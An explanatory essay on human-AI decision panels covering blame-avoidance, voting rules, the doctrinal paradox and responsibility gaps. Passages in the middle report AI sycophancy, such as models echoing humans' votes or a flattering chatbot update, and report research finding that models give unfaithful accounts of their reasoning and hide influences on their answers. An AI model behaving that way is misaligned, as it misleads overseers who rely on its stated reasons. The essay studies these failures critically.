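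Unlike the fact-checkers, a loan officer who earns commission has a reason to prefer one answer to another. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (2024) models an organisation that must choose what to tell such a person and when to let them decide. In the model, always keeping a human in the loop makes decisions worse for some of the people affected, unless the human's aims match the organisation's perfectly or the algorithm reveals the truth. Designing the algorithm only for accurate predictions, without considering how the human will react to them, has the same effect. A human vote on a mixed panel is therefore a safeguard only if that human shares the panel's intended aims.

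### Following the AI to avoid blame

A member may believe that the AI is wrong and still vote with it. If she overrules it and turns out to be mistaken, everyone can see that she had a warning. If she follows it and is mistaken, she can blame the AI. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model this as an extra personal cost for errors that go against a recommendation. When the AI recommends rejection, a human who minimises her own costs approves a case only if

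chance that the case is bad ≤ cost of a false rejection ÷ (cost of a false rejection + cost of a false approval + penalty for a failed override).

If a false rejection does 1 unit of harm and a false approval does 4, a panel member who faces no penalty should approve any case with at most a 20% chance of being bad. A penalty of 5 units for a false approval lowers that limit to 10%, so she rejects every case between the two limits even though she believes approval would be better.

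On the worked panel, this could eliminate the accuracy the humans add. When all three humans disagree with the AI, they are right 75% of the time. Suppose they know this, the two kinds of error do equal harm, and the penalty they face for a failed override is more than three times that for any other mistake. They will then never overrule the AI, and the panel's accuracy will fall from 92.8% to the AI's own 90%.

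McLaughlin and Spiess show that a recommendation can be worse than none, because the pressure to follow it may do more harm than its information does good. They suggest the AI should recommend the safe option less often if people are afraid to overrule it, and should answer "don't know" when it is unsure. Agarwal and colleagues found that showing people the AI's estimates in full worked best, but their participants faced no extra penalty for disagreeing with it.

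The theory needs testing on people whose careers are at stake. The radiologists in the MASAI trial made real decisions and still dismissed most of the AI's highest-risk flags, so fear evidently didn't stop them from disagreeing. The arbitrators in the NHS study risked no blame, so we can't tell from their many overrides how they would behave in a clinic.

The kind of accountability probably matters too. Someone who answers for outcomes has to worry about every override that goes wrong, however sensible it was. If reviewers instead ask how she reached her decision, she can defend a reasonable override that failed, but she also has to justify following the AI without reading the file. In a 1999 review of research on accountability, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think most self-critically when they know in advance that they must explain themselves to someone whose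 views they don't know and who cares about the process. In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported that people in a simulated flight task relied less blindly on an automated aid when accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Neither paper compared the two kinds of accountability among people advised by a modern AI, so the case for reviewing how members of a mixed panel reach their decisions is an inference.

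A panel could review a random sample of decisions in which members agreed with the AI, along with those in which they overrode it. If it investigates only overrides, members will soon learn that agreeing is safer.

### Paying for accuracy

Another way to reward honest judgment is to pay members with a proper scoring rule, under which people expect to earn the most by reporting the probability they actually believe. A common version would pay

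$100 × [1 − (outcome − report)²],

where the outcome is 1 if the borrower repays and 0 otherwise. A member who thinks there is a 70% chance of repayment expects $79 if she reports 70%. She expects $75 if she reports either 50% or 90%, and $70 if she reports 100%. A rule that simply deducted a dollar for each percentage point of error would give her $58 for honesty and $70 for claiming to be certain.

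Scoring rules give members much less incentive to work carefully if they can see the AI's verdict first. Suppose good and bad cases are equally common. A human on the worked panel who doesn't read the file can report 50% and earn $75. Reading it raises her expected pay to $81.25. If she can see the AI's verdict, she can copy it without reading the file and expect $91. Combining it with her own reading would earn her about $92, so reading the file adds only about $1. This is another reason to collect her report before showing her the AI's.

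Paying people for accuracy doesn't eliminate overconfidence, either. Agarwal and colleagues paid participants by a proper scoring rule that combined a bonus for each correct answer with a $20 lottery that accurate people were more likely to win. Still, 29% of the statements that participants called definitely false were true, and 16% of those they called definitely true were false.

Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of Strategic Voting*, point out that such methods work only if people don't care about the decision itself, and voters usually do. A director who stands to gain from a merger won't change her vote for a $100 bonus. A scoring rule also needs a known outcome, and a panel has none for rejected applicants or questions of value.

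### An AI that agrees too readily

An AI's training can give it habits that resemble a wish to please, even though it has no career to protect. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of answers, and people often like to hear that they are right. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it overly flattering and agreeable. In the clinical trial by Everett and colleagues, an AI that had seen clinicians' diagnoses often repeated them.

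If the AI on the worked panel sees the humans' votes and always joins their majority, the panel is right 84.4% of the time, the same as without an AI. If it switches sides in only half of the cases where it and one human disagree with the other two, the panel is right 88.6% of the time. Always joining the majority also makes the votes misleading, because a 3–1 decision with the AI on the winning side is then right 75% of the time, compared with 96.4% when votes are sealed.

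An AI is sometimes right to change its verdict. Han and colleagues saw many of their AI voters switch sides after the first round, usually because the vote count contradicted what they had believed, and the second round improved decisions for DeepSeek R1. The worked panel's odds give a benchmark for how much weight an AI should give to human opinions. One human who disagrees with the AI should never change its verdict, two would exactly balance its own evidence, and only three should persuade it.

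A panel can test this by giving the AI the same file several times and changing only the humans' views described in it. If the AI gives way to a single doubter, or does so more readily when the doubter is the chair, the panel has one more reason to hide the humans' votes from it.

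## Giving consistent reasons for a joint verdict

Many panels have to give reasons for their decisions. Even when each member has coherent reasons, majority votes can produce reasons that contradict the panel's verdict.

### The doctrinal paradox

Suppose two humans and an AI decide who receives a grant for home repairs. To qualify, an applicant must have a low income (condition A) and an unsafe home (condition B).

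| | Meets A? | Meets B? | Should get the grant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human 2 | Yes | No | No |
| AI | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the panel rejects the application, it can't tell the applicant which condition she failed, because majorities found that she meets both.

Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem in 1986 for courts with several judges, and Kornhauser later named it the doctrinal paradox. *Logics for modelling collective attitudes* (2017) gives the example of *Arizona v. Fulminante*, a US Supreme Court case. Only four of the nine justices thought, on their own reasoning, that the defendant should have a new trial, but majorities held that his confession was involuntary and that using it at his trial was not harmless. Justice Anthony Kennedy did not think the confession was involuntary, but he accepted the majority's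 finding that it was and cast the deciding vote for a new trial. *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) reports that Kornhauser and Sager admitted to having "no clear understanding of how a court should proceed" in such cases.

### Why changing the voting rule doesn't help

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, proved that the problem goes beyond majority voting. They ask three things of a voting rule:

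- it works for any combination of opinions, provided each member's own opinions are coherent (universal domain);
- it counts all members equally (anonymity);
- it treats all questions alike and settles each one only by the votes on that question (systematicity).

They also ask three things of the panel's answers:

- for every statement, the panel accepts either the statement or its opposite (completeness);
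- it never accepts both (consistency);
- it accepts whatever follows from the statements it has accepted (deductive closure).

No rule can meet all six requirements when the questions include two conditions and whether both hold.

On the grant panel, three statements have exactly two supporters each: the applicant meets condition A, she meets condition B, and she does not meet both. A rule that counts members equally and treats all questions alike must accept all three statements or none of them. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the panel accepts none, completeness requires it to accept that she meets both conditions, which implies that she meets A, a statement it did not accept.

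Giving the AI a heavier vote doesn't solve the problem. List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, explains that if a panel stops counting members equally but keeps the other requirements, the only rules left let one member decide everything. In the example panel of three humans and an AI that breaks ties, both conditions can pass on the AI's casting vote even though all three humans reject the application. This happens if the AI accepts both conditions, one human accepts only A, another accepts only B and the third accepts neither.

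A panel therefore has to give up one of the requirements.

| Requirement it gives up | Way out | Effect on the grant panel |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | Members talk until their views are closer | The conflict may disappear, but nothing guarantees it |
| Anonymity | One member, such as the chair, settles the matter | The verdict is that member's |
| Systematicity | The panel votes on the conditions and derives the verdict | It approves the application |
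| Completeness | The panel accepts only statements with more than two-thirds support | It decides nothing |
| Consistency | The panel accepts contradictory statements | Its answers can't guide a decision |
| Deductive closure | The panel ignores what its findings imply | It finds that she meets both conditions and rejects her |

List and Pettit consider the last two unattractive. Voting only on the application also gives up completeness, because the panel takes no position on either condition.

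Panels that estimate numbers have the same difficulty. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, give the example of three experts who estimate a country's productivity per worker, its number of workers and its GDP. Each expert's figures are consistent, but the median productivity times the median number of workers is €2,756 billion, while the median GDP estimate is €2,900 billion. Similarly, if a lending panel published its members' median estimate for each of the chance of default, the loss in a default and the expected loss, the expected loss might not equal the product of the other two.

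### Voting on the conditions or on the application

Most panels choose between premise-based voting, in which they vote on each condition and derive the verdict from the results, and conclusion-based voting, in which they vote only on the application. A panel that uses premise-based voting approves every application it would approve under conclusion-based voting, and some others. It therefore makes more false approvals and fewer false rejections.

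The figures in the table below hold if each human on the grant panel is right about each condition 75% of the time, the AI is right 90% of the time, and all these judgments are independent.

| | Premise-based | Conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects an applicant who meets both conditions | 19.0% | 28.5% |
| Approves an applicant who meets only one | 9.0% | 6.3% |
| Approves an applicant who meets neither | 1.0% | 0.5% |
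| Reaches the right verdict for the right reasons | 81.0% | 71.5% |

In the last row, premise-based voting succeeds when the panel is right about both conditions, and conclusion-based voting when most of its members are.

If half of applicants qualify and the other half fail exactly one condition, premise-based voting is the better choice unless a false approval is more than about 3.5 times as harmful as a false rejection. *The doctrinal paradox* (Alabert and Farré, 2018) proves a similar result for equally accurate members. Premise-based voting is always better when the two error rates matter equally. For three members, it remains better until the weight given to the false approval rate, divided by the weight given to the false rejection rate, exceeds the members' odds of being right. Members who are right 75% of the time have odds of 3 to 1, so the false approval rate would have to matter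 more than three times as much.

Bovens and Rabinowicz show in *Democracy and Argument* that conclusion-based voting can be right more often when few applicants qualify, especially on a small panel of less accurate members. This is because it more often reaches the right verdict for the wrong reasons. For example, a member who wrongly thinks an applicant's home is safe still votes correctly to reject her if her income is too high.

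Rejecting even an unsuitable job applicant for the wrong reason, though, gives them grounds to contest the decision, as Hartmann and Sprenger (2011) point out in *Judgment aggregation and the problem of tracking the truth*. They prove that, under some reasonable constraints, a panel of equally accurate and independent members is more likely to judge the whole situation correctly with premise-based voting than with any other procedure. Bovens and Rabinowicz add that premise-based voting makes decisions easier to challenge, because it puts the panel's findings on record.

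Voting on each condition also makes it easy to keep the AI out of value questions. The AI could vote on the applicant's income but not on how unsafe a home must be to deserve public money.

But premise-based voting can approve something that nobody on the panel supports. In an example from List and Pettit, three workers decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different condition, so every condition passes 2–1 even though all three oppose the purchase. A panel that has to defend its decisions might reasonably reopen such a case.

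Members can also manipulate a premise-based vote. Human 2 on the grant panel thinks the home is safe. If she expects to lose that vote, she can pretend to doubt the applicant's income too, which defeats condition A and the application with it. Dietrich and List prove that, for connected questions like these, no voting rule can prevent manipulation while also giving consistent answers, accepting every coherent set of opinions, counting members equally and staying neutral between competing sets of answers. Sealed votes make manipulation harder because members have to guess how the others will vote. Strategic voting is less of a worry if all members want the right decision. *Premise-Based versus Outcome-Based Information Aggregation* (de Clippel and Eliaz, 2012) finds that premise-based voting then makes better use of members' information in groups of any size, though the advantage is usually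 marginal in large groups.

### Are an AI's stated reasons its real ones?

Premise-based voting makes the panel's findings fit its verdict, but it doesn't show why the AI voted as it did. The AI's explanation can be convincing without being faithful, that is, without describing what actually produced its vote. For example, if a caseworker has written "looks eligible to me" in the margin of a file, the AI might accept condition B because of that note but cite the surveyor's photographs as its reason.

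In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested for this kind of omission by giving language models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

Other Anthropic researchers traced the internal steps by which an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. The model estimated the rough size of the sum and worked out its last digit in parallel. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the standard school method of carrying the one.

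In another 2025 study, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether it is shorter. Some models gave the same answer to both, with a plausible argument each time. The estimated rate of such rationalisation was 13% for GPT-4o mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. Yet the same Claude model had left out the hint three-quarters of the time in Chen's experiment, so an AI can be very consistent and still not disclose what influenced it.

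Written reasoning may be more revealing on hard problems. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that when a model can't solve a task without writing out its steps, those steps have to contain much of the computation. But an AI can answer many panel questions, such as whether a photograph shows a dangerous crack, without writing out steps. All these models are now old, and newer ones may be more or less faithful, so a panel should test the AI it uses. It can check whether the verdict changes when it removes the facts the AI cites, and then when it alters something the AI never mentions, such as the caseworker's note or the applicant's name.

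### What to publish when the AI's vote decides

On the grant panel, the AI's vote decides a condition only when the humans disagree about it. One human then votes with the AI and has her own reasons. If she wrote them down before seeing the AI's verdict, the panel can publish them without asking anyone to adopt the AI's reasons. The same is true of the worked panel, where the AI needs at least one human on its side to win a vote.

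Conclusion-based voting doesn't guarantee this. In the opening example, Human 2 and the AI outvote Human 1 and reject the application, Human 2 because she thinks the home is safe and the AI because it thinks the income is too high. If Human 2 signed a letter that gave the AI's reason, she would be defending a finding she believes is false.

Along with the split and its past accuracy after similar votes, the panel could publish, for each condition that the AI's vote decided:

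- a statement that the result would have been different without the AI;
- the reasons of the human who agreed with the AI;
- the facts in the file that the AI cited, described as its stated reasons.

The facts can justify the finding even if they didn't cause the AI's vote. If the surveyor's photographs show a collapsing ceiling, the home is unsafe, whatever caused the AI's vote. A human may therefore adopt a reason that the AI suggested if she has checked it against the file and would defend it herself. She may also, like Kennedy, accept the panel's finding as binding while saying openly that she disagrees with it.

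A rejection is difficult to explain when the AI vetoes an application that every human member approved. If the human members check the file again and still find no reason to reject it, the panel can honestly offer only the AI's track record. That record can show that the AI is usually right, but it gives the applicant nothing specific to correct or dispute. A panel that owes applicants reasons should therefore review the case again before letting such a veto stand.

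### People's reasons are unreliable too

One reply is that humans don't know why they decide things either. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that shoppers choosing among four identical pairs of stockings tended to pick the rightmost pair. The shoppers gave other reasons, and almost all denied that position had mattered. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the switches, and often gave reasons for choosing a face they had turned down.

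These experiments undermine any rule that excludes an AI merely because its explanations may be unfaithful. But they don't show that human and AI explanations are equally unreliable. Choosing stockings is very different from judging a file under published criteria, and nobody in them had to defend a choice to someone who could overturn it.

Human and AI members each have a safeguard that the other lacks. A panel can run an AI on the same file a hundred times with one detail changed, while a human who has read the file can't read it afresh. A human who gives a reason can expect colleagues to hold her to it in the next case, and she risks her reputation if she ignores it. A hidden influence on one AI may also push thousands of decisions in the same direction, whereas different human readers are more likely to have different biases. It makes sense to judge reasons from both by whether the file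 supports them and whether the member applies them consistently, and to run the extra tests on the AI because they take little effort.

### Do those who lose accept the decision?

In political science, "losers' consent" is the willingness of people who don't get their way to accept a decision as legitimate. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could strengthen it. They asked 181 people in the United States to vote on three proposals about work, such as a $30 minimum wage, and told them each time that the majority had voted the other way. About half first explored a chart of other people's likely views and listened to recorded interviews about those people's experiences. An AI had conducted the interviews and estimated the views.

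People who explored the chart trusted the decision more than those who saw only the result (by 0.71 standard deviations) and felt they understood it better (by 0.77). They were also somewhat more willing to comply (by 0.34), but that difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.06). Their support for the policies themselves hardly changed.

Giving people a say didn't significantly increase their trust in the decision. Half of the participants had a 45-minute interview with the AI. They felt more heard, but the chart increased their trust much less than it did for the others. Fulay and colleagues suggest that they had invested more in the process and so resented losing more.

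No AI voted in this experiment, so we can't tell from it whether people would accept a defeat caused by an AI's vote. Research on decisions made entirely by algorithms is mixed. In 2018 Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found that people disliked machines making moral decisions, in medicine and law for example, but minded less when the machine only advised. In ten studies published in 2022, however, Gizem Yalcin and colleagues found that whether a human or an algorithm decided mattered less to rejected applicants than to successful ones. Successful applicants were less pleased to be accepted by an algorithm than by a human. Rejected applicants found it easy to blame the decision-maker in either case.

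A panel should be careful about treating acceptance as proof that its procedure is fair. In Fulay and colleagues' experiment, the majorities were simulated, and the researchers chose the profiles on the chart to match a result they had fixed in advance. Participants who saw the chart still trusted the decision more.

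## Dividing responsibility for a joint verdict

Suppose the panel in the worked example unanimously approves a block of flats, and one of its balconies later collapses. Each human member can truthfully say that the building would have passed without her vote, and can add that she expected the others to catch anything she missed. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands, in which it is hard to say who is morally responsible for a decision because many officials contributed to it.

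An AI member makes the problem harder, because punishing an AI seems pointless and its makers may have an excuse. Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that people are responsible only for what they control and understand well enough to choose differently. One of his examples is a system that learns to diagnose lung cancer from microscope images. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. A false alarm harms a healthy patient, but the designers made the best trade-off available. Matthias says there is a responsibility gap when nobody has enough control over a machine to answer for its actions.

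Matthias's diagnostic system works in places that have no experienced pathologist. He remarks that if an expert could check every verdict, nobody would need the machine. A mixed panel does have human experts, so we need to ask how much of the AI's share of the responsibility falls on them.

### Voting power and degree of responsibility

One way to start is to measure how much each vote affects the result. On the worked panel, letting the AI break ties has the same effect as giving it a weight of 2 and each human a weight of 1, with a total of 3 needed to approve.

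The Banzhaf index counts how often each member is pivotal across all the ways the others could vote. The AI is pivotal whenever the three humans are not unanimous, which happens in six of their eight possible combinations of votes. A human is pivotal only when the other two humans both oppose the AI, which happens in two of eight combinations. The total is 6 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 12 pivotal positions, so the AI has half the voting power and each human has a sixth. The AI has only two-fifths of the total weight, so power is not proportional to weight.

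The index treats every combination of votes as equally likely. With the accuracies in the worked example, the AI is pivotal in 56% of cases and each human in 11%, which raises the AI's share of power to 62.5%.

Voting power depends on the rules, so it can't distinguish a human who approved the building from one who objected. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from the votes that members actually cast. A member's degree of responsibility for the result is

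1 / (*k* + 1),

where *k* is the smallest number of other votes that would have to change before hers became pivotal. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other votes must change, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six has a degree of 1. Anyone who voted for the loser has a degree of 0.

If the panel in the worked example approves unanimously, each human would become pivotal if the AI changed its vote, and the AI would become pivotal if one human changed hers. All four members therefore have a degree of responsibility of 1/2, even though the AI has more voting power. If the AI and one human outvote the other two humans, the AI and that human are already pivotal, so each has a degree of 1.

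The two measures differ because the Banzhaf index averages over all possible votes, while the degree of responsibility describes a single vote. The AI is pivotal more often than a human, but when both are pivotal, the result depends equally on each. Degrees of responsibility also aren't shares of a fixed total, and in both of these votes they add up to 2.

In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern first work out how blameworthy a group is and then divide the blame among its members with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages what each member adds over every order in which the group could form. The table uses a simplified version, in which a group is fully to blame if its members could have stopped the approval by changing their own votes.

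| Who voted to approve | AI's degree | Each approving human's degree | AI's share | Each approving human's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four members | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| The AI and two humans | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| The AI and one human | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Three humans | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |

People's judgments of responsibility seem to follow the degrees at least roughly. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) reports that the measure qualitatively captures how people allocate responsibility. Gerstenberg, Halpern and Tenenbaum (2015) found that people assign a committee member more responsibility the closer her vote was to being pivotal, and more if she voted against her own party.

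These numbers don't determine who deserves blame. Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility she should expect to have, given what she knew when she acted, or perhaps what she ought to have known. In their example, only one of the ten marksmen in a firing squad has a live bullet, and none of them knows who has it. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

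We can apply the definition to the worked panel, assuming good and bad cases are equally common. A human who approves a bad case has an average degree of responsibility of only 0.13 for letting it through, because the other members usually stop it. If she read the file and found it convincing, she thinks there is a 25% chance the case is bad, so her degree of blame for a false approval is about 0.03. If she approved it without opening the file, the chance is 50% and her degree of blame is about 0.07.

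The measure rightly gives the careless member more blame. But it ignores people's intentions and the alternatives they had, and Chockler and Halpern agree that a moral judgment needs both. A member who wanted to please the developer would get the same degree of blame as an honest colleague with the same beliefs.

### When no human on the panel is responsible

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, put alternatives back in. On their account, a person is morally responsible for an outcome if

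- she acted autonomously, as someone able to plan and respond to reasons;
- her action was one of the outcome's causes;
- she had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise.

Their test for a cause handles unanimous votes well. An action is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual actions that was enough to produce the outcome, but would not have been enough without that action. Suppose three walkers lift a tree trunk off an injured jogger when two could have managed. Each walker is a cause of the rescue, because any two of them could lift the trunk but none could lift it alone. Likewise, the AI's vote plus any one human's was enough to pass the building, so all three humans helped cause the panel's approval.

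A member meets the third condition if she had a reasonable option that was less likely to make her a cause of the result, even if she couldn't have changed it. A vote to reject can't help cause an approval, so a member who voted to approve isn't excused because the proposal would have passed anyway. A bank teller has an excuse if she could have stopped a robbery only by risking her life. A panel member whose employer dismisses anyone who overrules the AI has a similar but weaker excuse.

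A responsibility void is an outcome for which no individual is responsible. If we assume that an AI can't bear moral responsibility, the panel has a void whenever the AI's vote was the only cause of its decision. This can't happen in the hybrid confirmation tree or on the worked panel, where the AI needs at least one human vote to win. But it happens routinely if the AI can veto approvals. In the 1,000 loan applications, a veto would block 90 that the human majority had approved, including 76 from borrowers who would have repaid, and no human vote would have helped cause those false rejections.

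The humans may still be responsible because they agreed to join the panel. Braham and van Hees point out that a member who voted against a decision could be responsible for it if the vote could not have gone ahead without her joining the committee. By that reasoning, people who agree to serve with an AI that has a veto bear some responsibility for how it uses the veto.

Voids can also arise on panels with only human members. In Philip Pettit's example, described in the previous section, workers vote separately on three conditions and end up buying a safety device that all of them oppose. Pettit argues that nobody is individually responsible, because each worker can say she was against it. Braham and van Hees reply that each worker could have voted "no" on every condition. The void exists only if it is unreasonable to expect members to misreport their beliefs. It does seem unreasonable to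 expect this of experts, whose job is to report what they believe, so expert panels that vote on conditions are more prone to voids than boards that vote on interests.

*The problem of no hands* (Duijf and Van De Putte, 2021) shows that some rules allow voids even when members are free to vote untruthfully. In its example, three experts advise on a farming policy. The policy passes if it creates no inequality among farmers and either produces a food surplus that society needs or produces no surplus when society doesn't need one. All three experts find that the policy would create no inequality but would produce an unneeded surplus, so the committee rejects it.

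Suppose that the rejection is a mistake. Denying that there would be a surplus would help an expert avoid it if the committee decided that society didn't need a surplus, but could hurt if the committee decided that society did. No other vote is clearly safer, so each expert did as much as possible to avoid the rejection, and nobody is responsible for it.

The void arises from a condition that sometimes counts in favour of the policy and sometimes against it. Duijf and Van De Putte prove that voids can't arise if every condition always counts in the same direction, as on the grant panel in the previous section, where a low income and an unsafe home always help an applicant. Their proof doesn't cover rules that require unanimity on a condition, and it assumes that every member can bear responsibility, so it offers less protection against voids when one member is an AI.

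### When members are responsible for different things

Responsibility is also harder to divide when a panel chooses among several candidates, because members can be responsible for different features of the result. *Voids or Fragmentation*, by Braham and van Hees, gives the example of a hiring committee whose votes are tied among three candidates until the chair breaks the tie by voting for Ben. Ben and Alice are social choice theorists, while Charlie is an econometrician. The member who voted for Alice is responsible for the appointment of a social choice theorist but not of a man, and the reverse is true of the member who voted for Charlie. Only the chair is responsible for every feature of the result.

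If an AI had the casting vote instead and the other votes were the same, no human would be responsible for every feature. The casting vote therefore matters more for responsibility on a panel that chooses among three or more options than on the worked panel, where the AI can break a tie only in favour of something that at least one human supports.

Braham and van Hees prove that such fragmentation is hard to avoid. With three or more possible outcomes, a procedure that never leaves a void and never makes members responsible for different features must give one person the power to choose any outcome. They would rather accept fragmentation than voids or a dictator.

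*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) sets a more demanding standard, under which every outcome must have at least one member who is individually responsible for it. When members have perfect information, the only procedures that meet this standard are "elected dictatorships", which select one member and let her choose freely. The hybrid confirmation tree does this in disputed cases by letting the second human decide alone.

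*Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) studies the opposite problem, in which several people share responsibility and each person's part becomes unclear. If two members decide in turn, they can avoid this only by letting one of them dictate the result. With more than two members, a majority vote on paper ballots also avoids it.

### Who carries the AI's share?

After a unanimous approval, the Shapley calculation assigns half the blame to the AI. If the AI can't be blamed, either somebody else takes that half or nobody does.

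Perhaps the humans who voted with the AI should bear its share of the blame. Each of them read the file, judged the building safe and could have voted to reject. Each would be responsible for that judgment if the fourth member were human, and the AI's agreement doesn't make them less responsible. We can divide the blame this way if we treat the AI's vote as a fact about the situation, like the reading of a faulty instrument. Only the three humans acting together could then have stopped the approval, so each bears a third of the blame and none is left unassigned.

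The same calculation gives a harsher result when the AI and one human outvote the other two. That human carries all the blame, even though the decision would have gone the other way if the AI's vote had counted the same as hers and a tie meant rejection. She is responsible for her own vote, but she didn't decide how much the AI's vote should count.

The case for holding designers and deployers responsible rests on their decision to delegate to the AI. Porter argues, in a thesis on unforeseen harms from autonomous systems, that responsibility traces back to the people who made that choice, even if they later had no control over what the system did. Although they can't predict which building the AI will get wrong, they can predict that the panel in the worked example will make about 72 mistakes in every 1,000 cases, and that the AI's wrong vote will be pivotal in about 56 of them. Even Matthias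 allows that manufacturers may be responsible for failing to advertise a machine's dangers properly.

Deployers have a good defence if the AI reduces mistakes. The human majority would have made 156 mistakes in the same 1,000 cases, and giving the AI a vote prevented more than half of them. The deployers seem to deserve credit for that, although it is little comfort to someone whose building the humans alone would have rejected. Porter's view fits this distinction because, under it, deployers are blameworthy only if they had no purpose that morally justified delegating. The problem of many hands may also return among the deployers, since the vendor trained the AI, an official bought it, and a committee set its weight.

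A different answer is to hold the panel itself responsible. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in their 2011 book *Group Agency* that some organised groups are agents in their own right. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, sets three conditions for being an agent: having something that works like beliefs, something that works like goals, and the ability to act on the two together. Economists and political scientists can't explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents, so List argues that we have provisional grounds for thinking that firms and states, unlike a crowd of pedestrians, are agents.

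Holding a group itself responsible has a clear appeal when an institution does great harm. Storrs-Fox's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* begins with Britain's infected blood scandal, in which the National Health Service gave thousands of patients contaminated blood products despite a known risk. Blaming only individual doctors and officials would leave out the organisation they worked for. Pettit also warns that if groups escape responsibility, people will have an incentive to avoid blame for harm by acting through them.

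Not every mixed panel is a group agent. A standing board that has its own policies, follows its precedents and revises its views when they conflict is a plausible candidate. If four members judge scans in separate rooms and a computer adds up their votes, we can explain every verdict from the votes and the rule, and attributing beliefs to the panel adds nothing. To be morally responsible, a group agent must also be able to reason about what it ought to do, which a board can do in a meeting but a vote-counting program can't.

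List thinks that an AI might become a responsible agent under some conditions. Until then, he suggests, regulators should permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if developers build it to function as a moral agent or someone has agreed to take on its liability. Da Silva (2022) replies in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability* that requiring moral AI is too onerous, and that an agreement to take on liability works only if it applies principles of group responsibility that we already have reason to accept. If Da Silva is right, an AI on a panel doesn't call for a new kind of responsibility.

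People who disagree about whether the responsibility gap is real are partly talking about different gaps. Matthias's argument concerns control over the AI's own errors. On a panel where at least one human must support every decision, some human normally helped to cause each mistake and could have voted differently, so someone can almost always answer for the decision. An AI veto does create a gap among the panel's members, but the people who granted the veto can answer for it.

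Cases in which people are responsible, but not responsible enough, are harder to dismiss. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, discusses the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill as an example. Several individuals were responsible for the crash and its effects, but on leading theories their combined responsibility seems too small for all the harm. The collapsed balcony could be similar. Three careful people each made an ordinary mistake, an AI made another, and a sensible official gave the AI its vote. Each human deserves some criticism, but nobody deserves as much as the injured residents may feel someone should. An organisation can apologise and accept the duty to put things right, even if no individual's fault matches the harm.

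### The moral crumple zone

After an accident involving an automated system, people may blame whoever was closest to it, even if that person had limited control over the system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". They absorb the blame and protect the system and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's examples include Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control.

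The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 shows how blame can become concentrated. An Uber test car was driving itself when it hit her. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber's safety procedures. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and only the driver was charged. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had neglected her job, but Uber had designed that job to require a person to watch a car that seldom required intervention.

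In the worked example, the person most at risk of blame is a human who sides with the AI against two colleagues. This split accounts for 42 of the panel's 72 mistakes per 1,000 cases. An inquiry will find that two humans voted correctly, and that the wrong votes came from one human and an AI that can't be punished. The human deserves criticism if she was careless. But the panel would have made the right decision if the AI had voted correctly, and someone else gave the AI the casting vote.

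A person who shares decisions with a single AI can be even more exposed to blame. Suppose a bank's AI reads 1,000 loan applications and a loan officer must confirm the 820 it approves. If she has one eight-hour day, she can spend 35 seconds on each. Her signature makes her a cause of every bad loan, and she had the formal power to refuse any of them. But she had no reasonable opportunity to find the bad ones, so by Braham and van Hees's third condition, the people who set her workload are better targets for blame.

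Whether a human member shares responsibility for a joint verdict or just takes the blame for it depends largely on what she could have done. She needs time to read the case, information that would reveal a mistake, and authority to disagree without being punished. If she lacks any of these, her vote puts her name on the decision but gives her little control over it.

### How people assign blame

Research on causal judgments helps to explain why the nearest human attracts blame. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reviews earlier findings that people generally hold events close to an outcome more responsible for it than distant ones. People also tend to pick out free and deliberate human actions over natural events, and they assign more blame for actions that were intentional or had foreseeable effects. These tendencies all work against a human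 who signs a decision last. But another finding is that closeness hardly matters if the person nearest the outcome broke no norm and someone earlier did. A loan officer who followed a reckless procedure may therefore escape much of the blame if people learn who designed it.

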